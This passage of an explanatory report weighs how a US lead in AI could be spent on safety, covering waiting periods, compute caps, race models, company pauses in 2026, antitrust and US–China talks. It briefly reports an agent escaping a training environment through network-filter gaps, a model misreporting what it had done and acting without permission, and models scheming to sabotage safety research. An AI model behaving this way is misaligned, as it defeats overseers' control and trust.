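| The same, with a 60-day wait | 126 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| A 14-day wait | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks to Lifland's two milestones | Lifland |
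| The same | 37 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| Starting one pretraining run 6 weeks late | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| Capping capability research at 15% of compute | About a year to the intelligence explosion | Larsen and Dean |

During a waiting period, researchers keep using the last model that finished its wait. If each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the one before, they do in 60 days with the old model what they could have done in 40 with the new one, so they lose 20 days. If superintelligence is six models away, the waits delay it by 120 days in total. Nearer milestones come after fewer models, so the waits delay them less. If each model made research three times as fast as the last, researchers would lose 40 days in each 60-day wait.

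Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Postponing one run by six weeks has little effect because research continues, and the run can use whatever researchers discover in the meantime. Lifland thought the model's estimate of the resulting delay was slightly low, but even a full week would be only a sixth of the postponement.

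A compute cap slows research more than a waiting period does because it reduces both compute and the AI labour that depends on it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Larsen and Dean's cap would leave the company in their example with about 23% of its present compute for capability research. If labour stayed the same, research would run at about 52% of its former speed. But AI models supply part of the labour, and they need chips too. If labour fell by as much as compute, the speed would drop to 23%. A waiting period leaves compute unchanged and makes labour somewhat less productive. If using an older model reduced labour by 20%, research would still run at 88% of full speed.

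The choice between these brakes therefore depends on how much of the recent acceleration comes from AI labour. METR estimated that AI caused 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli put the share below half, arguing that a company whose researchers get more done has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. If Tadepalli is right, limits on compute would do more than METR's figure suggests.

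*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) goes further in the same direction. In its simplest model, algorithms improve only through compute spent on experiments, so halving the growth of compute also halves the growth in the length of tasks AI can complete. AI labour has no role in the model, and a waiting period would do nothing. This assumption is debatable, and rules out the kind of self-improvement that worries supporters of a slowdown.

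The dates also depend on assumptions. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, adapted the AI Futures Project's model by assuming that AI improves only a sixth as fast at judging whether a good test result means real progress. That moved the arrival of AI better than top experts from June 2027 to February 2029, a shift of 20 months, which is longer than any delay in the table. If that assumption is right, the world would have longer to prepare, but AI models would be less useful when the pause came, because safety research relies heavily on that kind of judgement.

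### Late months and early months

The strongest argument for waiting is that AI can do more of the safety work later. The roadmap predicts that models will become very useful for this work at about the point where they triple the labour going into AI research. If they also tripled the labour going into safety research, a four-month pause would produce as much as a year at the present rate. Researchers would also be studying models much closer to the ones that could take over, so their findings would be more relevant.

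This advantage has a limit. According to the roadmap, making models smarter beyond a certain level wouldn't speed up safety research, because humans would still have to understand the results before relying on them. The models doing the research might also be scheming, and a company that waits for more capable models also gets models that are better at sabotage.

A company that waits also has to recognise when to slow down. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) compares waiting to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even if the driver knows where the edge is, the brakes may work less well than expected. A company with a four-month lead that notices the threshold two months late may cross it before starting to slow down.

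The AI Futures Project argued that slowing down now would set a precedent and teach governments and companies how to do it, making a stricter slowdown easier later. Slowing down early also gives companies time to improve their security. If China's progress comes mostly from stolen American models and methods, the roadmap suggests that American companies could give up very little by moving only as fast as China would by itself. Westover suggested it may instead be better to continue until AI models can help secure the companies' systems, and then pause.

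If Parrack is right that extra compute will speed up research more as AI improves, lead time lost early will also be easier to recover. A company that spends two months of its lead now may regain them before the dangerous period, but it would have no time to regain months spent at the end.

In Gan's model, it is better to spend extra compute on safety early, because the knowledge accumulates. A company could therefore use compute to start building tests and securing its systems now, while saving most of the months in its lead for more capable models. The main drawback is that its customers get less service in the meantime. Deciding how many months to save is difficult because both the threshold and the length of the lead are uncertain.

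### Compute caps and case-by-case approval

Governments could decide how to use the time by following a fixed rule or, as Amodei prefers, by judging each model as it arrives. Westover described one version of case-by-case approval, in which a company has to convince outside auditors that a model won't cause harm or escape human control. If the auditors aren't convinced, the company stops development until it addresses their concerns.

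Westover's main objection is that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on loose judgement while companies pushed them to approve, so dangerous models could go ahead "with a stamp of approval". The rule could also hold American companies back for too long.

Approving models one at a time also misses dangers that don't come from using them. A company may discover a better training method and have it stolen before building any model that auditors would stop. And if a model's bad behaviour in public use or in a hacking test could trigger a halt, the company has a reason to avoid both. Outsiders would then know less about what AI can do.

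Westover would start with blunt limits. The government could stop companies from using models less than six months old for AI research, or limit their compute for that research to 10% of their total compute at the end of 2026, or to zero. Companies would use the time to improve security and alignment, and researchers would work on better ways to measure risk. The extra months could help make case-by-case approval work.

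But a blunt limit treats careful and reckless companies alike. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger has argued for blocking companies' internal use of new models, mostly as part of a system of risk assessments, instead of moving compute away from research.

In reply, Lifland and Dean (2026) judged in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* that compute caps are about as good as rules on internal use, or slightly better. A cap slows progress immediately, while a waiting period or a freeze on newer models has its larger effect later. They thought the two would work best together, and that supporting either would be sensible if only one was politically possible.

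### What a year can't do

Some people who want a slowdown think a year is far too short. Larsen and Dean think the year from their compute cap would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and Lifland wants many years. The roadmap's main alternative to trusting AI models is to copy human brains into computers so that people could work at AI speed. One very low-confidence guess is that this would take three to five years, even with powerful AI and an enormous effort.

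Amodei, who hopes to gain an extra year or two, is more optimistic and thinks people can make the risks "very small" with the right choices. He and Lifland both want more time, so their disagreement is mainly about how hard alignment is. A series of successful repairs on current models would support Amodei, while faults that kept coming back in new forms after each repair would support Lifland.

Other critics doubt that time by itself helps much. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) listed three things developers need: progress in safety, the ability to evaluate risk, and the ability to hold back capabilities. A pause directly provides only the last. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) called it a blunder to halt AI progress and then resume from a worse position. He was more sympathetic to pacing, but complained that nobody knew what it would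 mean in practice.

A company could reduce that danger by deciding, before it pauses, which test results would let it continue and what it will do if its lead runs out first. Larsen and Dean would use their year to set up a longer-lasting arrangement, such as Plan A or Plan S.

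## Whether a leader would slow down in practice

A leader that slows down bears all the losses, in customers or national power, while everyone shares the extra safety. Researchers have built mathematical models to work out when a leader would slow down anyway. The leading American companies also provided some direct evidence when they delayed their own work several times in 2026.

### Racing to the precipice

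The best-known model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed level of ability and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its speed is its ability minus s, and the fastest team wins. The chance that the winner's AI causes a disaster is 1 − s.

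A team scores 1 if it wins without a disaster and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival wins without a disaster, the team scores 1 − e, where e measures how much each team minds losing. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's ability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. Once the leader has chosen s, the follower has two options:

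- **Accept defeat.** The world avoids disaster with probability s, so the follower expects (1 − e)s.
- **Overtake.** The follower cuts its own safety level to just below s − Δ, which makes it the faster team. It then expects almost s − Δ.

Overtaking is better for the follower if s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader can therefore raise its safety level as far as Δ/e without tempting the follower to overtake. It has no reason to stop earlier, because a safer win is worth more to it, and it can't go above 1. So the leader chooses

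s = min(1, Δ/e).

If the lead is 0.2 and e = 1, the leader's safety level is 0.2 and the risk of disaster is 80%. If e = 0.4, the safety level rises to 0.5 and the risk falls to 50%. The follower then expects a payoff of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 if it loses and 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 if it overtakes, so it gains nothing by reducing safety to get ahead.

In the second case the leader gives up 0.5 in speed with a lead of only 0.2. It can do this because the follower is also careful and chooses a safety level of 0.3. The earlier limit of L months was based on a follower that runs at full speed whatever happens. A leader can spend more than its lead if the follower would rather lose than take a huge risk.

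Armstrong and his colleagues gave both teams the same e, but only the follower's matters in this derivation, as long as the leader wants to win. How careful the United States can be and still win therefore depends on how much Chinese leaders mind losing. In the earlier two-country game, a world led by the rival was worth half as much as one led by your own country, so e = 0.5 and a lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of 0.4. If Chinese leaders see an American victory as permanent domination, their e is close to 1 and the same lead allows a safety level of only about 0.2.

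The race also gets more dangerous as more teams join. Suppose e = 1 and each team's ability is a random number between 0 and 1. With two teams, the average gap between the best two is a third, so the average risk of disaster is 67%. With three teams, the gap is a quarter and the risk is 75%. With five, the gap is a sixth and the risk is 83%.

More surprisingly, Armstrong and his colleagues found that information increases the danger. With two teams and the same assumptions, the risk is only 50% if neither team knows its own ability or its rival's, because each chooses a safety level of 0.5. When abilities are public, a leader with a close rival takes almost no precautions, and leaders who are far ahead don't take enough extra care to make up for it. Better estimates of the American lead could therefore make the race riskier if they show that the lead is short.

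The teams in this model choose once and can't respond to each other afterwards, whereas real companies and governments can. The model also doesn't represent time, so we can't tell whether a six-month lead is closer to 0.2 or 0.8.

### Three companies and one prize

Papers from 2026 look more closely at companies. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes one by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms choose how fast to advance towards a safety threshold that rises over time. A disaster would hurt both firms. They can race forever if the risk is low, but won't if it is high. A slow pace is harder to sustain when capabilities are hidden. Armstrong and his colleagues found the opposite about information. The findings probably differ because firms that interact repeatedly need to see whether the other is also holding back.

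Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues studied an industry with a fixed pool of resources. According to Gan, they found that splitting the pool among more companies shifts resources towards speed.

Gan's model has three companies, each of which chooses what share of its own compute to spend on making AI models more capable. Safety research always gets 5%, and customers get the rest. A disaster at any company ruins all three. Otherwise, one company wins a commercial prize worth half of the industry's total value, and arriving earlier improves a company's chances. A company a year ahead of two equal rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three are level.

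Gan started from the AI Futures Project's example of 18 months at full speed with a 75% risk of disaster, then worked out when a company would accept one more month of delay:

1. Arriving a month earlier is worth 0.25% to the company because it prefers its profits sooner, and another 2.5% because it is more likely to win the prize. Together that is 2.75%.
2. The company counts only a third of the danger that its speed adds, because the model divides the industry's total danger equally among the three companies.
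3. A month of delay therefore has to reduce the total danger by three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%, before the company accepts it.

Under a rule that slowed all three companies equally, nobody's chance of the prize would change and the companies would count all of the danger. A month of delay would then be worth accepting if it reduced the danger by just 0.25%. (These percentages refer to the cumulative hazard, a running total of the chance of disaster, which is close to the ordinary probability only when the risk is small.)

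| Who slows down | Compute for capability research | Months to AI that beats top experts | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| One company | 0.06%, with rivals at 35% | 69, with rivals at 20 | 57% |
| All three, by at most a year | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| All three, with no time limit | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

The 20 months for the rivals comes from Gan's formula for arrival times. A company that slowed down alone would arrive about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize would drop from 33% to about 1%. The industry's risk would fall by only 27% as much as it would under a common rule.

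The number of companies also matters. Two companies would spend 11% of their compute on capability research and run a 53% risk, while four or five would spend 95% and run an 81% risk.

These results depend on strong assumptions. Gan assumed that racing companies spend half their compute on capability research, then set the intensity of competition in the model to produce that figure. The model therefore shows how much companies would have to care about winning to race that hard, but not whether they care that much. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a racing company accepts a month of delay if it cuts the danger by at least 1.7%, which is still about seven times what the common rule requires.

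The model also leaves out foreign rivals. A common rule with no time limit would add 51 months, many times the American lead over China. Even with a one-year limit, the rule would use up an eight-month lead, unless China gets at least a third of its progress from the United States.

Gan found one way to slow the companies without limiting them directly. If every company published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, so they would all choose the pace the common rule would set. But Chinese companies could read the discoveries too, so the United States would give away much of the lead it was trying to use for safety.

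### People playing an AI race

Models of this kind assume that people respond rationally to danger. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave by pairing participants and asking them to choose between safe and unsafe development in each round. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff, but it also raised the player's chance of a setback after winning or tying the race.

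The chance of a setback grew with the share of unsafe choices, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Each race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round, so players didn't know how long they had. The main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs, who made 2,888 decisions after the first round.

Both of the researchers' preregistered hypotheses failed. Players chose unsafe development about as often with a maximum risk of 90% as with 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. When the researchers then explored the data, the clearest pattern was that players responded to each other. The odds that a player made an unsafe choice were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just made one, at least when the player was level with the opponent and had just played safe.

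Players who were behind also chose unsafe development more often than players who were ahead, which gave the paper its title. In one version of the analysis, each step of lead cut the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. The p-value for this result was 0.048, just under the usual limit of 0.05. A p-value is the chance of seeing a pattern at least this strong if there were no real effect. In another version, which did not account for what players had done in the first round, the p-value was 0.113.

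The two figures apply only when both players had just played safe. If a player had just made an unsafe choice and the opponent hadn't, being ahead made another unsafe choice slightly more likely. The researchers found the pattern only after their original hypotheses had failed, so another experiment would have to confirm it.

The result is weak evidence of how states would behave. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, but an AI disaster could also kill people in the other country. The game had no treaties, inspectors or generals, whereas government decisions involve many people and take months. Every pair also competed under the same rules, with no comparison group that didn't race, so the study can't show that competition itself made people less careful.

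Players' responses to their opponents may be more useful for judging a slowdown. Players were more likely to switch to safe development after their opponent played safe, which gives some support to Irving's idea that a company could pause and see whether others follow. The researchers also simulated which strategies would spread over time. When the maximum risk was 90%, the most successful strategy was to start safe and then copy the opponent. At 60% it was to start unsafe and then copy, and at 10% it was to play unsafe every time. So a careful first move works best when each side thinks it is in serious danger itself.

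### Delays that companies chose

The companies had more to lose than the players did, but they still slowed down. Their main delays in 2026 were:

| When | Company | What it delayed | For how long | What prompted the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July and August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks | The Hugging Face attack and early tests of a model called Astra |
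| From August 7 | OpenAI | The release of GPT-6 Astra | Until September 3 | Signs that it could be a dangerously good hacker |
| Late September | OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | Until its fixes passed further tests | An agent got out of a closed training environment |
| September 28 | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled | Poor results on alignment tests |
| November 30 | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next generation of models | At least six weeks | No incident |
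| November 30 | Anthropic | Use of new frontier models for capability research | 14 days for each model | No incident |

*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the August pause was the first time OpenAI had halted any AI development over safety. OpenAI had promised in its Preparedness Framework, an internal policy, to pause development if a model reached a "critical" level of hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on August 7 that the company could no longer rule this out for Astra. So OpenAI chose this delay, but it had also committed itself in advance.

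OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the pause gave the company time to secure its research systems and expand its monitoring. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs, then restarted the large run on August 28.

OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" but gave no total. Outside experts told Forlini that investigating the Hugging Face attack had probably used $4 million to $15 million of compute. This is a small fraction of the $25 billion to $75 billion that Scott Alexander expected OpenAI to spend on training GPT-6.

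The new monitoring may slow research more in the long run. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring adds about 20% to the compute needed for the work it covers. If it covered everything a company did, and research speed grew with the square root of compute, research would slow by about 9%. The real effect should be smaller, because the monitoring covers only some of the work.

OpenAI apparently kept its position despite the August delays. When it released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, it said the model was better than Anthropic's most advanced ones (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*). This is the company's own comparison, made at a product launch, but it suggests that a leader can take several extra weeks without falling behind.

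OpenAI paused again in late September, after an agent exploited a gap in its network filters. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the company wouldn't resume training the model involved and planned to start a new run with better alignment. This set OpenAI back more than waiting would have, because it gave up whatever compute it had already used on that model.

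A few days later the company also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. According to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

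Cancelling a release protects the public from that model but doesn't necessarily slow AI development. Zeff reported that OpenAI would work on the safety of future models, which it expected to be even more capable. By November it had launched GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presented as its new frontier model. Customers had waited about a month longer for an upgrade while the company kept improving its models.

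Anthropic's delay of its next model is the clearest example of a company slowing down before something went wrong. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reported that the company had moved the start of pretraining from November to January. It would use the time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft, and would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January. Amodei wrote that neither a security incident nor a credible fear of one prompted the decision, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

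Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's nearest rival is three months behind, six weeks is half its lead. But Lifland estimates that such a delay puts off dangerous capabilities by only a few days. The two judgements are compatible because Anthropic could lose six weeks of sales from its next model while losing very little research progress.

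Anthropic's other changes could slow it more. Constantin reported that it had moved dozens of technical staff from its core capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and was now moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capability leaders. It had also paused general releases of new frontier models until it improved its tools for detecting misuse, which delayed some launches. Amodei called the 14-day wait an experiment that might get longer.

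Until February, Anthropic's policy required it to halt training if a model reached a certain threshold and the company couldn't be certain that the model would be safe. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, it replaced this rule with a more flexible one, partly because an executive saw no sense in binding the company while competitors were "blazing ahead". In November, it chose a delay whose length it controlled. Amodei still thinks that stopping or pausing AI development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable.

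Outsiders can't always tell why a company slows down. Mowshowitz pointed out that circumstances sometimes force Anthropic into the right or wrong decision in ways that aren't obvious. OpenAI's pauses followed a major public embarrassment, and Anthropic announced its delay less than two weeks after it started selling shares on the stock market. All the delays with a known length were shorter than the few months that separate the leading companies. Companies that cared most about staying ahead would keep their delays this short, although it is also possible that the repairs didn't need more time.

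### A delay that the government forced

On June 5, Anthropic called for the leading companies to slow down together but did not offer to pause alone. Four days later it released Claude Fable 5, which topped every major benchmark and briefly made Anthropic the clear leader among publicly available models, according to The Next Web. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and it allowed them back on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

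So the government can make the leading company withdraw a model within days. But it was worried about one company's safeguards and let the others carry on. The order also concerned models Anthropic had already finished, so it did little to slow work on the next ones.

The 19 days do show that a government can impose a delay about as long as those OpenAI chose for itself. To spend the country's lead on safety, the government would have to impose similar delays on every American company near the frontier, and on training models as well as releasing them.

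### The White House Accord

The government took a gentler approach with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) Gan describes four layers of checks that each company agreed to set up:

1. Internal controls to monitor how capable and how well aligned its models are, including in hacking and biological and chemical threats.
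2. An internal team to make sure that the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the company's board to oversee the results.

On December 3 the White House set deadlines for some of this. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), the companies agreed to form their safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. The minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the companies may hire their auditors a month before the standards for the audits are settled.

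The accord is voluntary and has no penalties, although its text leaves open the possibility of turning the commitments into law. The companies don't have to publish the audit results. The accord also doesn't limit how fast they develop AI, so each company would gain as much from speeding up as before. Gan therefore concluded that it wouldn't slow the race.

The audits could still make the race safer. In Gan's model, if the audits led every company to spend 25% of its compute on safety research instead of 5%, the risk of disaster would fall from 75% to 54%. But the companies would also raise capability research from 50% to 75% of their compute, because extra safety makes speed less dangerous. If a common rule also limited capability research, the risk would fall to 4%.

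In that example, the companies have no compute left for customers. That works in the model because only the final prize matters, but real companies need revenue to pay for their chips. They would probably speed up less than Gan's figures suggest, so the audits might reduce risk more. Gan also didn't model how well the auditors would do their job. With enough access, the same auditors could later check whether companies were obeying a speed limit.

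### Short leads and antitrust law

A company's American rivals are so close behind that it can't slow down for long unless they do too. But an agreement between the companies to improve their products more slowly could violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, which forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict trade.

Lawfare explains that the legal risk of a pause depends on how companies design it. Under one proposal, by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, companies would test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop work on it and notify the other companies, which would pause work on similar models. The companies would resume once researchers had dealt with the danger and the models met agreed safety standards. If each company decided for itself whether to pause, there would be little antitrust risk, because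 there would be no agreement. A more binding commitment would make each company more confident that its rivals would stop, but it would also increase the antitrust risk.

Calls for a slowdown have already led to one lawsuit. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the company that includes xAI, alleging that public support for slowing down from the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

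The subscribers will probably need more than the public statements. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court ruled that such a case needs facts suggesting an agreement, and that companies behaving in the same way isn't enough. The Court has also held since 1961 that antitrust law generally doesn't stop competitors from jointly asking the government for new rules, and much of what Amodei and the others wanted was government action. A private promise to delay particular models would be easier to challenge in court. Even a weak lawsuit could make companies more cautious about talking to each other, since they would have to pay lawyers and might have to hand over internal messages.

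Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Altman thought safety work needn't wait for one. They may have been thinking of different kinds of work. OpenAI didn't need permission to pause its own training or cancel a model, nor did Anthropic to delay pretraining. But a waiver would matter if the companies wanted to agree on how much compute each could use for capability research.

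Gan's results help show why antitrust officials might treat a pacing agreement differently from price-fixing. At any given level of AI ability, companies that limited capability research would have more compute left to serve customers. But customers would also wait longer for better models, and Gan didn't calculate whether they would be better off overall. The Justice Department already weighs the benefits of some joint research and standard-setting against the harm to competition, instead of banning them outright. The White House Accord could test the limits of this approach, because the companies agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Lawyers at Crowell & Moring have warned that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns.

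Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's question in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could make it safer for companies to share test results and warn each other about dangerous models. It would do less to protect a binding agreement to limit speed, because private parties could still sue even if regulators chose not to act.

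Legislation would avoid much of this problem. If Congress imposed a waiting period like the one Amodei proposes, companies would be obeying the law instead of making an agreement with each other.

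## Whether a lead can be turned into an agreement

Congress can make American companies slow down, but slowing Chinese companies takes an agreement with China. People disagree about whether being ahead helps the United States get one. Some want to negotiate while holding a long lead. Others think China would be more likely to trust a country that had already slowed down.

### What a lead is worth in a negotiation

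In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei described how a long lead might produce a deal. Democracies would gain a clear advantage in AI, partly by limiting their rivals' access to chips, and then offer to share the benefits with countries that stopped competing. Eventually even their worst adversaries would be better off accepting than fighting a stronger opponent. Bessent similarly said that the two countries could set up a safety protocol only because the United States was ahead.

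On this view, the follower signs because a deal keeps it from falling further behind. The earlier two-country game shows how that might work. If both countries rush, the race is worth 0.50 to the country that finishes first and 0.20 to the other.

| Follower's chance of finishing first | Value of racing to the follower | Value of racing to the leader |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 25% | 0.275 | 0.425 |
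| 0% | 0.20 | 0.50 |

In this example, going slow together on equal terms is worth 0.675 to each country, so both should want a deal however long the lead is. A longer lead makes the follower willing to accept worse terms, but it raises what the leader demands by the same amount.

The main reason to sign an agreement is the danger of AI. If both countries think AI is perfectly safe, a follower with a 25% chance of winning values the race at 0.625 and the leader values it at 0.875. The total, 1.5, equals what a shared world is worth to the two of them combined, so no deal can help one without hurting the other. Races also cost money, which gives both sides some reason to stop. But a lead mostly affects the terms of a deal, and it can't replace a shared fear of AI as the reason to sign one.

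The follower also has to believe that the lead will last. If it expects to catch up, it can wait and get a better deal later.

Lifland's opening pause would instead be a sign of good faith. Because pausing uses up some of the lead, a country that planned to race would be more reluctant to fake a pause than to make a false promise. A visible pause could therefore raise the rival's confidence that the leader will go slow past 46%, the point at which going slow becomes the rival's better choice in the two-country game.

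### The American nuclear monopoly

For four years after July 1945, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. Its leaders almost immediately began to argue about how to use that advantage. In September 1945 Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, urged President Truman to approach the Soviet Union directly and offer to stop making and improving bombs if Britain and the Soviet Union did the same. Stimson warned that Soviet distrust would grow if Americans negotiated with the weapon "rather ostentatiously on our hip".

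Truman didn't make the offer. His Secretary of State, James Byrnes, hoped the bomb would strengthen his bargaining position at a meeting of foreign ministers in London that month. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, joked about the bomb and conceded little, and the meeting ended without an agreement.

In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to a United Nations commission. Its main terms were:

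- An international authority would own or manage all atomic work that could threaten world security, and would license and inspect the rest.
- Countries that broke the rules would face punishment, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto it.
- Once the controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of the ones it had and share what it knew about producing them.

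The Soviet Union would therefore have had to admit inspectors and give up its own programme while the United States still had bombs. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would ban the bomb and destroy existing ones within three months, and work out controls separately. The United States would then have taken the risk first, giving up its roughly nine bombs before it could check what the Soviet Union was doing.

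Soviet leaders had other reasons to refuse. Most members of the United Nations sided with the United States, so the veto was their main protection there. They didn't want a foreign authority running part of their industry or inspecting their closed country. Stalin had also ordered a full-scale bomb programme in August 1945. The United States continued its own programme too, and exploded a bomb at Bikini Atoll less than three weeks after Baruch's speech. The commission approved his plan on the last day of 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but Soviet opposition blocked it in the Security Council.

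American officials misjudged how long the nuclear monopoly would last. Several scientists expected it to end within about five years, but General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, thought it might last 20 years, partly because he believed the Soviet Union lacked good uranium. In 1948 the CIA put the most likely date for a Soviet bomb at mid-1953. It repeated that estimate on September 20, 1949, three weeks after the Soviet Union had tested its first bomb.

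The historian David Holloway estimated in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that spies saved the Soviet atomic programme one to two years, shortening the American lead. He also concluded that the American monopoly probably made Stalin more careful about using force but less willing to compromise, because he didn't want to look weak. Gregg Herken's *The Winning Weapon* (1980) describes how American officials overestimated how long the monopoly would last and what they could get with it.

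This is evidence against the idea that a lead gets rivals to negotiate. It is only weak evidence that showing good faith works, because Truman never made the offer Stimson proposed. Holloway also thought that Stalin would have been an obstacle to almost any better outcome.

A pause did help in 1963. In June President Kennedy announced that the United States, which was well ahead in nuclear weapons, would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Eight weeks later the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. But the three countries had been negotiating for years, and each side could detect the other's atmospheric tests from a distance. Underground tests were harder to detect, and the treaty left them legal.

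### Where the comparison fails

China already has strong AI models, so it has more to offer in return for American restraint than the Soviet Union did in 1946, when it could give up only a bomb it had not yet built.

A misaligned AI could harm the country that built it, while a nuclear bomb mainly threatens its target. If they believe in the danger from AI, the United States and China therefore have more to gain from restraint than the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1946. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) argues that Chinese leaders might support limits to protect the Communist Party's rule, which a rogue AI could threaten by causing nationwide chaos. It suggests they worry more about an American company rushing out a dangerous model than about a Chinese company doing so.

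Supply restrictions might work better for AI than they did for nuclear weapons. Groves tried to buy up the world's best uranium, but the Soviet Union found its own, some of it in the parts of Central Europe it occupied. Advanced chips are harder to replace, though Chinese companies can smuggle some.

The biggest difference is time, because the talks on Baruch's plan failed after six months, about as long as the entire American lead in AI. A president would also need private companies to carry out any deal, whereas Truman's government owned every bomb.

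### The talks of 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that they agreed to hold talks between their governments. According to Fudan University, The Wall Street Journal had reported that the likely topics were loss of control of frontier models, autonomous weapons, and attacks by non-state groups using open models.

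Bessent, who led the American side, originally aimed to keep powerful models away from non-state groups and thought meetings could begin within four to eight weeks. According to Quartz (2026), by July the two sides still had to settle who would attend and what they would discuss, and China wanted technical talks instead of political ones. Earlier talks in Geneva in 2024 had stalled. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, therefore recommended a modest exchange of technical practices that kept export controls out of the negotiations.

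The talks were never likely to include a slowdown. On September 8 Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Twelve days later he met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, *Bessent*, 2026). The officials kept chip controls out of the discussion (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). China's commerce ministry said the two countries held their first AI dialogue during this round of trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

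Xi made a state visit to Washington later that week. Afterwards both governments announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular AI dialogue, with the next round in November. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it wasn't clear which incidents would count or what the two sides would tell each other, though some people compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump said during the visit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

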